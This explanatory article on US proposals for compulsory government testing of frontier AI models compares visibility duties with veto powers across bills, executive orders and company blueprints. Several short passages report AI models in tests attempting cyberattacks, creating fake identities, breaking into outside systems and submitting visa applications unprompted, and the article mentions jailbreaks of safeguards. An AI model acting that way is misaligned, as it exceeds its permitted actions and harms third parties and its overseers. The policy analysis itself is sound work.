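# Mandatory government evaluation of frontier AI models: visibility requirements and veto powers

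## What do "visibility" and "veto" mean in the testing of AI models?

Mandatory government evaluation of frontier AI would require the developers of the most capable AI models to let a public body test their models, usually before release. In the United States, such testing now rests on voluntary agreements between companies and the government. Bills in Congress, think-tank plans and proposals from AI companies would require it by law. Their backers agree on most of the dangers worth testing for but disagree about what should follow a bad result. A visibility requirement gives officials or the public information about a model but lets the developer decide whether to release it. A veto power lets a government delay, block or reverse the release.

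### Frontier models and the bodies that test them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and few companies build them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have testing agreements with the US government. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek also build advanced models.

"Most capable" is too loose for a statute, so lawmakers usually count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Anthropic's (2026) policy framework sets the compute threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, but covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a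 year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Compute is only a rough measure of danger, and Anthropic expects that the amount needed to train a dangerous model may fall. It suggests that lawmakers may later want a threshold based on what models can do.

The danger is catastrophic risk, mainly from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control of AI systems. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

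A pre-release evaluation tests a model for such dangers before the public can use it. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, the evaluation covers the model's capabilities, its safeguards, and the risk that remains in the finished system. Capability tests examine how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. Under the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA's copy), a defunct Senate bill, officials would first have set a baseline for a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threat without the model, then checked whether the model increased it. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit a user's access to those capabilities. Testers try to get around them, which practitioners call jailbreaking. The remaining risk is a judgement based on both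 the capabilities and the safeguards. A model with strong hacking skills may pose little risk if only vetted defenders can use it, but much more if the public can.

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can take place in classified facilities. CAISI's budget is small for this job. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), which argues for compulsory vetting, puts it at $15 million.

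Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release and studies how to make them safer. Its stated purpose is to inform governments. Early in the institute's life, techUK (2024) reported that the institute did not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe". This matters for the American debate because a veto requires someone to turn test results into a yes-or-no decision.

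The question became pressing in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications on its own. The White House had opposed most AI regulation, but within about a month it turned to pre-release testing, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. In tests over the summer, models attempted cyberattacks and created fake identities without instructions to do so, Eastern Eye reported in August.

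### Five levels of government power

Proposals for government testing fall along a scale of five levels, from no compulsion to full control over release.

At the lowest level, voluntary access, the government tests a model only if the developer offers it. The CAISI agreements are the usual example. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that both companies have since renegotiated them. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also keeps testing voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement.

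Compulsory reporting comes next. It requires the developer to disclose what it knows about a model, but doesn't require officials to examine the model themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments by the day the model is deployed. California, New York and Illinois have already passed frontier-safety laws with reporting duties, which raises the question of preemption, or whether federal law would override state law.

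Compulsory evaluation requires the developer to submit a model for testing. OpenAI proposes compulsory evaluation of the most capable models by CAISI, which would have no power to approve or block a release. Reporting and evaluation duties of this kind are visibility requirements.

The first veto power is the order to correct or suspend. Release is lawful by default, and the government intervenes case by case. For example, in the European Commission's text of the EU's AI Act, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that these requests are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

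Prior approval, the strongest level, makes release unlawful until the government consents, as with new drugs and new types of aircraft in the United States. *Certified Safe* (2024) develops such a regime for frontier AI, modeled mainly on aircraft certification.

The answers to three questions show a proposal's place on this scale more reliably than its label does: what is compulsory, who bears the burden of proof, and what happens if the government does not respond.

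| Level | What is compulsory | Who bears the burden of proof | If the government says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Nothing | Nobody | Release may go ahead |
| Compulsory reporting | Disclosure | Nobody, since release does not depend on the contents | Release may go ahead |
| Compulsory evaluation | Submission to testing | Nobody, since release does not depend on the result | Depends on the missed-deadline rule |
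| Order to correct or suspend | Obedience to an order | Usually the government | Release may go ahead |
| Prior approval | Consent before release | The developer | Release stays unlawful |

S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill reproduced on Congress.wiki, would forbid a developer to deploy an advanced system unless it meets its duties under an Energy Department evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. That clause does not create a veto over models that test badly, because the ban punishes a failure to take part and is not triggered by a bad result. Sexton writes in his memo that the aim is not to hand the government a standing veto, but he also wants a model that fails its review kept off the market, which is a veto. Because he wants the judgement made before every frontier launch, his proposal is close to prior approval.

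The 2024 Senate bill would have required developers to run a government-designed evaluation and submit the results. An official could then have opened a review lasting up to 90 days and prohibited the release. Release would have been unlawful only if the official issued a prohibition. Although the bill resembles a licensing scheme, it would not have created one, because a model could have been released if the official did nothing.

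American drug law once had a similar weakness. *Certified Safe* recounts how a liquid medicine containing a toxic antifreeze chemical killed more than 100 people in 1937. The next year, Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But a firm could sell the drug if the Food and Drug Administration did not refuse it within 60 days, so the short deadline favoured the applicant. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials for effectiveness.

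### One model at five levels

Suppose a company finishes training a model called Petrel on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 May. Petrel is large enough to meet every threshold above. In April, testers find that a determined user can get past its safeguards in an afternoon, and that Petrel will then find and exploit flaws in hospital software with little help.

Under voluntary access, the company does not have to show Petrel to anyone. If it gives CAISI access to the model, it learns of the finding in April and can repair the safeguards, postpone the launch, or release on 1 May as planned. It can also withdraw from the arrangement before the next model.

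Under compulsory reporting, the company may still release Petrel after publishing an account of its capabilities and an assessment of the risk. It must publish these by 1 May, though it may redact details that would help attackers. There may be no government test, so this example assumes that the company's own staff discovered the weakness. The FRONTIER Act would add one constraint by requiring large developers to write a safety framework and comply with it. If the company had committed in its framework to hold back a model with Petrel's weakness, a release on 1 May would break the law. Without that commitment, the constraint would be weak, except where government minimum standards for frameworks supplied the missing requirement.

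Under OpenAI's version of compulsory evaluation, the company must give Petrel to CAISI before release. CAISI reports the weakness and recommends a fix. The company may launch without following the advice, but it must disclose the findings and its response, so customers, journalists and courts would know what it knew. If CAISI misses its legal deadline, the company may launch without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its analysis of the blueprint, concludes that the requirement is therefore only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. If Petrel instead had to wait until the testers finished, the visibility requirement would work as a veto, because an understaffed office could keep the model off the market for months without ever finding fault with it.

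If the government has a power to issue orders, the company can launch on 1 May unless someone acts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would hold that power, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the steps. The Secretary could issue a provisional emergency order that lasts 45 days, so one signed on 28 April would run to 12 June. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. While an order suspending deployment is in force, the company may not release Petrel. It can meet the conditions for lifting the order or demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify it. The finding about hospital software might not be enough for an order, because the bill requires an "imminent" catastrophic risk, meaning one that is present or impending, and lawyers could argue at length over whether a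 breakable safeguard amounts to one. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could instead seek remedies if an evaluator found that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards in place. In extreme cases the remedies would extend to models already on the market, so they could apply to Petrel even if the finding came in June.

Under a prior approval scheme like the one in *Certified Safe*, the company would have needed permission to begin training Petrel. During training, the company and the regulator would have drawn up a list of requirements, with an experiment to show that the model met each one. The April finding would mean that Petrel failed a requirement, so the company could not release it on the first of May. Officials would not have to prove that the model was dangerous or issue an order to block it. The company could repair the model and try again,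 or give up the release.

In most of these versions, Petrel is running on the company's own computers from 1 March, and its engineers can use it. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for licensing, warned that such use blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. The 2024 Senate bill defined deployment as access outside the developer's custody, so a prohibition under it would not have stopped the engineers from using Petrel. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop them.

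Internal use of AI models matters most when they are used for AI research. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. OpenAI reports early signs of RSI in current systems. A company could go through this process for months with models it doesn't plan to sell, and a test required only at public release would come too late to inform anyone about it.

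## What can the US government do without a new law?

Without a new law, federal officials can influence the release of a frontier model by asking the developer to cooperate or by using a power that Congress granted for another purpose, such as controlling exports. The Trump administration tried both in 2026. It built a voluntary testing system in stages from May to December. In June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, his administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to a new model.

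### From testing agreements to an executive order

The system began in 2024, under President Biden, when Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with the body now called CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, as JBizNews reported in *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* that officials were not blocking releases, but it expected the reviews to have some influence on how and when models came out. Sexton wants a compulsory system partly because a company can leave this one at any time.

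That same month the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett went further, comparing frontier models to drugs and saying they should be "proven safe" before release. Taken literally, that would mean requiring prior approval. By 12 May the industry had pushed back and the administration had dropped the idea of drug-style review, according to *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, an article by the AI education company SmarterX.

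Even a voluntary scheme met resistance. Trump had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May, at an Oval Office event with technology executives, but he cancelled because he disliked the text. Newsday reported him as saying that the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had also raised concerns about the effect on industry. According to the news outlet NOTUS, the biggest change in the final version was reducing the government's preview from 90 days to 30.

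Trump signed that version on 2 June 2026, according to the White House's official text. Much of the order is about defending government computers against cyberattack, but Section 3 covers frontier models. The Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to set up a process. They had to consult several other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce through NIST, the parent of CAISI. The order does not name CAISI.

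The departments had to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners, who use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

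The 30-day window therefore ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose the company behind Petrel, the imaginary model in the previous section, wanted to give it to hospital security teams on 1 May. Government access would start on 1 April at the earliest, and the public launch might not come until June. Petrel would probably count as a covered model because it is good at hacking. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had little hacking ability.

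Under one clause, nothing in Section 3 of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of AI models. Officials therefore cannot base such a requirement on Section 3, but the clause does not stop them from using powers they hold under other laws. The order also sets no rule for what happens after a missed deadline or a bad result. Its closing section creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that joins the programme and waits for an answer has no legal claim to one under the order.

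### The August framework and the September accord

On 4 August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to go over the finished framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to it. The administration chose not to publish it, so the thresholds, the models covered and the names of the trusted partners stayed secret. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would learn the details. Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that smaller labs were unhappy and Senate Democrats complained of "unpredictable" governance. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter urging Trump to release the framework.

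There is a fair case for keeping the tests secret. Published hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on them. But that does not explain why the public cannot know how long a review lasts, who makes the decision, or how a company can respond to a finding.

Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which concerns the companies' own controls. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

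*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four commitments in the two-page accord. They had no dates at first, but on 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines.

| Commitment in the accord | Deadline agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
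| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. No law currently enforces the commitments, though the text says it may later make sense to turn them into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NPR also found that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's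 Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

The accord changes little for government testing. The auditor works for the company and reports to its board, and the government receives no new right to examine a model. The accord could make voluntary review more useful if CAISI received the auditors' reports, but the four commitments do not include that.

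Officials have since put more pressure on the signatories. In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told AI companies to report such behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Even so, the December deadlines are voluntary. The auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

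### What existing laws can compel

The administration had a legal reason to keep asking for cooperation. An executive order, such as that of June 2026 or that of December 2025 on state AI laws, instructs federal agencies. The president can impose a duty on a private company only if a statute allows it. On 5 May, while the White House was still considering a review system, Ball and Frazier (2026) concluded in *Kicking the Tires* that there probably wasn't such a statute. Dean Ball is a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, and Kevin Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas.

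The existing law most likely to allow mandatory evaluation was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed so that the government could obtain what it needed for national defence in an emergency. Biden relied on it in a 2023 order that required AI developers to test their models, and Trump rescinded that order in 2025. Ball and Frazier go through the act part by part. Title I lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and give them priority. Title III provides loan guarantees, grants and other incentives for making critical goods. Neither lets officials examine a product that the government is not trying to buy or have made.

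Title VII comes closer because it lets the government gather information from companies. Officials can take testimony and inspect a firm's books, records and property, and the Commerce Department can use the title to assess the country's industrial base. But the government usually uses these powers to find weak points in supply chains that matter for war or other emergencies. Ball and Frazier think an order to hand over an AI model for vetting does not fit that purpose. An order to report test results would be easier to defend under the same power, since it resembles a demand for records. Existing law may therefore offer some support for compulsory reporting, but whether it allows compulsory evaluation is in doubt.

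They quickly dismiss two other statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act deals with foreign threats in a declared emergency, and the Communications Act of 1934 regulates communications by wire and radio. Using either to justify reviewing American AI companies' models would stretch the text further than courts would be likely to accept.

Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary period instead, in which CAISI would test a model for two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, it would tell CISA. If the director of CISA then decided that a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently, money would become available from the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which can pay for vulnerability assessments, threat hunting and network protection. The money would help possible victims prepare, and the company would remain free to release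 the model. Ball and Frazier expected companies to agree, partly to avoid blame for a later attack and partly because cooperation was the best way to keep a compulsory regime "off the table".

Their article did not discuss export controls, which the Commerce Department uses to restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, but the administration used them against Anthropic five weeks later. These controls can stop a company from supplying a product, but they are poorly suited to making a developer submit a model for testing. The government therefore had a clearer legal route to suspending a model than to examining one. A visibility requirement would authorize it to examine models but not to suspend them.

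### Has voluntary review become a veto?

Ball came to believe that the voluntary system was not voluntary. When Trump signed the June order, Ball warned that it would establish "a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime", and later that month he wrote that events had proved him right, as SmarterX recounts. He wants independent auditors to check companies instead of having the government review individual models. Sexton, who wants compulsory vetting, agrees that the current system is not voluntary. In his August memo for the think tank Third Way, he writes that a standing government veto over which models reach the market "is already the status quo".

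Both rely heavily on what happened to Anthropic's Fable 5. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that, in Sexton's account, effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. No systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 more dangerous than its rivals. Another company had discovered a jailbreak and alerted officials who had played no part in the earlier safety tests. Sexton cites a *Wall Street Journal* headline that traces the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

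In the other case, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of users at the government's request soon after the Fable 5 directive, according to SmarterX. SmarterX mentions no order or statute, so the government appears to have used informal pressure.

Some other restrictions in 2026 were the companies' own choice and involved no government veto. Anthropic decided in April not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Ball and Frazier describe how it gave access to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and NPR mentions no government request.

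Procurement has played a smaller part. By May the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after a falling-out, but a blacklist only affects what the Pentagon buys, so it did not keep any model from the public. Sexton asks whether the Fable 5 directive was a further punishment, since OpenAI received no such order for GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities.

The Fable 5 directive was a veto in the ordinary sense, because a government order took a model off the market. It counts as an order to correct or suspend, since Anthropic could lawfully offer the model until officials acted. Sexton's account includes none of the protections that the FRONTIER Act would require for an emergency order, such as a written finding, an expiry date or a hearing. The treatment of GPT-5.6 was closer to prior approval, if officials had to agree before a wide release.

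OpenAI may have had the legal right to refuse. But it had just seen a competitor lose access to its own market, and Ball's economic argument helps explain why a company in that position would comply. A developer earns back the cost of training a frontier model mostly in the first few months of wide availability, so accepting a short delay costs it less than a suspension of unknown length. Neither SmarterX nor Sexton describes a company that refused such a request, so the consequences of refusing remain a guess.

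Ball's argument is weaker on the role of the June order. The framework for carrying it out was not finished until August, so it could not have produced either restriction. The Fable 5 directive rested on export controls and began with a tip from another company, and the administration could have issued it even if Trump had never signed the order. The order may have signaled that officials expected to see models early, but it did not provide the means of coercion. Ball also had an interest in the outcome because he was about to join OpenAI, though he said the views were his own.

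"Standing veto" is also too strong for the evidence. Officials were still not blocking releases in May. Both interventions date from June, and the administration reversed the formal one. Sexton cites no court ruling that upholds this use of export controls, and a company might win if it sued. Ball predicted that the government's approach would "break the AI industry within three to six months". At the end of September, NPR reported that the technology companies were still spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. But Ball's prediction is hard to judge because it assumed that the restrictions would continue, and they were removed.

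The two critics have a stronger case when they call the government's power unpredictable. Ball complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved for wide release. He added that almost nobody setting AI policy in government had worked at a frontier lab, and that officials had fired a new head of the AI standards centre within days. Outsiders could not learn the requirements from the August framework, which was secret. When the Fable 5 restrictions ended, the administration never explained its decision or said what Anthropic had changed to make the model safe, so the next developer to receive such a directive cannot learn from that case how to get the order lifted.

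## How would compulsory testing without a veto work?

Compulsory testing without a veto would partly address the complaint that the controls of 2026 were unpredictable, because a statute would specify who must submit a model, how long the test may last and what consequences follow. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 is the fullest proposal of this kind. No American statute yet requires such a test, so the closest evidence comes from state laws that require developers to publish safety policies and report accidents.

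### OpenAI's blueprint, in order

OpenAI first proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and fund it to evaluate models, write standards and certify outside assessors. Its director would report to the Secretary of Commerce or another cabinet-level official. CAISI would get hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the federal semiconductor programme, so that it could recruit quickly and pay competitively. Researchers from outside government could join temporarily. National security and scientific agencies would lend specialists and data, and CAISI would gain access to classified computers able to run frontier models.

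The test would become compulsory only "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". OpenAI does not give a date or say who would decide when CAISI is ready, so a bill that copied the wording could leave testing voluntary for years. Sexton put CAISI's budget at $15 million, while a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year, according to Fatima Faisal Khan's markup of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan expects the main costs to be expert staff and classified facilities, because running a finished model costs much less than training one. Faster hiring would not close the pay gap with industry. Because few people outside the frontier companies have the expertise, staff would move back and forth between those companies and their evaluator, and the blueprint has no rules on recusal or cooling-off periods.

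Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models before public release. OpenAI leaves the threshold to lawmakers and asks them to define when a new version of a model needs a new test, so that developers can keep releasing in stages. If the law counted every update as a new model, the testing queue would fill up. OpenAI alone released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. If the law counted too few updates, a developer could add a lot of capability in small steps without another test.

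After each test, CAISI would recommend mitigations. For Petrel, the imaginary model that can attack hospital software, it might suggest limiting the hacking functions to vetted security teams until the safeguards improve. The company could take the advice or release the model unchanged, as long as it published the findings and its response. It could also get other opinions by showing the model to independent researchers and other testers before or during the review.

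The design depends heavily on that publication duty, and OpenAI says little about it. The blueprint doesn't set a format or date for publishing, or say who would settle disputes about what may stay secret. OpenAI would let companies redact the separate transparency reports they would write about their own models, to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that these categories are broad enough to cover almost anything. It recommends standard contents, a named office to receive the reports, a confidential unredacted copy for a regulator, and someone to rule on contested redactions. The same measures would suit the test findings. Without them, Petrel's developer might satisfy the law with a sentence saying that CAISI had found some cyber risk and the company had dealt with it.

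OpenAI's plan is firmer about government use of AI. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems on government computers and devices unless the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. In sensitive settings, agencies also could not buy products that rely on unevaluated models. The Institute for Security and Technology counts this among the more enforceable proposals because the government controls its own purchasing and needs no new authority. The institute also sees a risk that agencies would end up buying from a few established companies.

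A developer that wants federal contracts would therefore have a good reason to submit its model. It would have less reason to fix the model, since the ban depends only on whether an evaluation took place. Under the rule on missed deadlines, the developer could sell to the public "without penalty" if CAISI ran late, but because of the ban it might lose its federal customers until somebody finished the test. Congress could avoid this by recognising evaluations from other qualified bodies.

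Besides the test, OpenAI proposes annual independent audits, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and periodic outside assessments of models that companies use internally, including their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" because the federal law would build on laws the states wrote first.

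### How findings could change what a developer does

If CAISI cannot stop a release, its findings matter only if other people act on them. The quickest effect would be on the company's reputation. A company that published a serious warning and released the model anyway would have to defend the decision to journalists, its own staff and its investors. This pressure is strongest when one model looks clearly worse than its rivals. If every leading model received a similar warning, each company could answer that its rivals had received one too.

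Business customers could respond more precisely than the general public. A hospital deciding whether to connect Petrel to its systems would care about the April finding and could demand changes before signing a contract. But a customer can only protect itself, and the hospitals most at risk from Petrel might never buy it. An attacker with a subscription would welcome the finding that Petrel's safeguards were weak.

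Courts would become involved after an injury. OpenAI wants liability rules that preserve accountability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour (general immunity) for companies that follow the rules. A published warning would help an injured person prove that the developer knew about the danger. Khan calls this part of the blueprint a stance rather than a standard, because it leaves out the standard of care, who could sue, and whether compliance would shield a company or merely count as evidence of care. The last omission matters because developers would have more financial reason to follow CAISI's recommendations if doing so gave them a partial defence in court.

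Of the audiences for test results, lawmakers are the slowest to act, and OpenAI gives them the most attention. It wants CAISI to supply the facts for decisions about safeguards, international coordination and the pace of AI development. California's legislature reasoned similarly when it passed its own disclosure law. The act's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that "a robust and transparent evidence environment" can protect consumers, draw on industry's expertise and recognise good safety practice. Such evidence can improve the rules for later models, but it does little about the model whose test produced it, which may have been on the market for a year by the time a bill passes.

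Officials might also act on a finding immediately, under powers they already have. The blueprint would leave export controls in place, and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used those against Fable 5. A CAISI report about Petrel could therefore lead to a suspension even though CAISI had no power to order one. Congress would have to restrict these other powers too if it wanted test results never to lead to a government block.

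### Why OpenAI left out a veto

OpenAI argues that no single company should decide the pace of AI development and that elected governments should choose the rules, but that policymakers don't yet have enough information to choose well. It therefore wants to build a source of that information first. The same blueprint leaves every release decision to the company, which is in some tension with this argument. The two positions are compatible if testing is a first stage, and OpenAI does say that CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities as the risks become clearer. However, nothing in the blueprint would start a second stage, so Congress would have to pass another law.

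OpenAI also doubts that a new institution could do everything at once. It wants Congress to add duties gradually, each with the staff and money to carry it out. Khan shares the worry because CAISI would have to learn evaluation, standard-setting, certification, coordination and the measurement of self-improvement at the same time, and all of them are scientifically immature. This is a fair argument for withholding a veto from CAISI in its early years. An inexperienced evaluator's mistake would keep a safe product off the market only if the evaluator had a veto; otherwise it would produce a misleading report that others could dispute.

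OpenAI also thinks that releasing models in stages is beneficial and that a review should not discourage it. Its last reason is that it prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper". These are respectable arguments, but they also suit OpenAI's commercial interest in releasing models quickly. Anthropic has the same interest, yet eight days later it proposed that government should be able to block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests.

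Khan's main objection is that "mandatory" becomes "closer to 'advisory'" in this design. Without the power to withhold permission, CAISI would work like a government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure rule. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that this is workable for most of the framework, and credits OpenAI with avoiding a single government censor between a company and its release. The problem is with catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo deaths from an engineered disease, and publishing a warning does not stop the model's release.

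How much the lack of a veto matters depends on how often developers would release a model despite a clear warning, and nobody has good evidence on that. Companies do sometimes hold back a valuable product. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI halted a rollout over safety concerns. But each company was acting on its own judgement of its own tests. A company that disagreed with CAISI's methods, or expected a rival to release first, might decide differently. A rule that works nine times out of ten could be adequate for ordinary fraud or faulty code but inadequate for a model that could help start an epidemic.

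### What happens when the testers run late

Khan's second objection is that the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose CAISI has two test teams, each test takes one team 30 days, and the law gives CAISI 45 days. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. Suppose each submits a model on the same day.

The teams finish the first two models on day 30 and begin the next two. On day 45 those tests are half done and the fifth model's test has not begun. Under OpenAI's rule, all three developers may now release their models. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission to release. If the extension lasts 30 days, the teams finish the third and fourth models on day 60 and start on the fifth, whose developer may release it on day 75 with the test half done. If the law bars release until a model's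 test result is in, the fifth developer must wait until day 90.

| Rule for a late test | Fully tested before release | Released without a finished test | Last model may go out on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release allowed at the deadline | 2 | 3 | Day 45 |
| One 30-day extension | 4 | 1 | Day 75 |
| Release waits for the result | 5 | 0 | Day 90 |

The rule also determines how many people CAISI would need. A team can complete only one full test in 45 days, so testing all five models by the original deadline would take five teams. Three teams could finish in 75 days, because each could test two models, and two teams could finish in 90. A government that wants short waits and complete tests has to pay for staff who will be idle in quiet months.

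The problem would not show up in annual figures. Two teams could finish about 24 tests a year, far more than five, if models arrived at even intervals, but here they fall behind because the models arrive together. Competition could easily cause this clustering, since a company that hears of a rival's launch has reason to hurry its own. A developer that expected a bad result could also submit its model when the queue was long and let the deadline pass.

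A hold has the opposite weakness, since a testing backlog can block a release as a veto would. The fifth developer waits 45 days beyond the deadline, and a government could punish a company by underfunding the testers or moving that company to the back of the queue. An extension limits this danger because it ends on a known date. The extension would work better if CAISI tested the most worrying models first instead of in order of arrival, so that the one model released without a finished test was the one least likely to cause serious harm. The law could also require the developer to tell customers when a test was incomplete, because OpenAI's publication duty covers findings and an unfinished test may not have any.

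### What three state laws already require

California, New York and Illinois have adopted the disclosure part of this design. Their laws require developers to describe their safety practices and report certain incidents, but leave testing to the companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the oldest of the three. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

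SB 53 has two tiers. Developers that reach only its compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines much as the FRONTIER Act does. The law does not set a standard for the framework. A company has to explain whether and how it manages these risks, so it can choose modest commitments and keep them.

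Before deploying a model, a large developer must also disclose its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators took part in them, as the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* explains. Some information goes only to the state. The law firm O'Melveny notes that large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services their assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This duty covers unreleased models, which a test triggered by public release would miss. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, and the state attorney general enforces the law.

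Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

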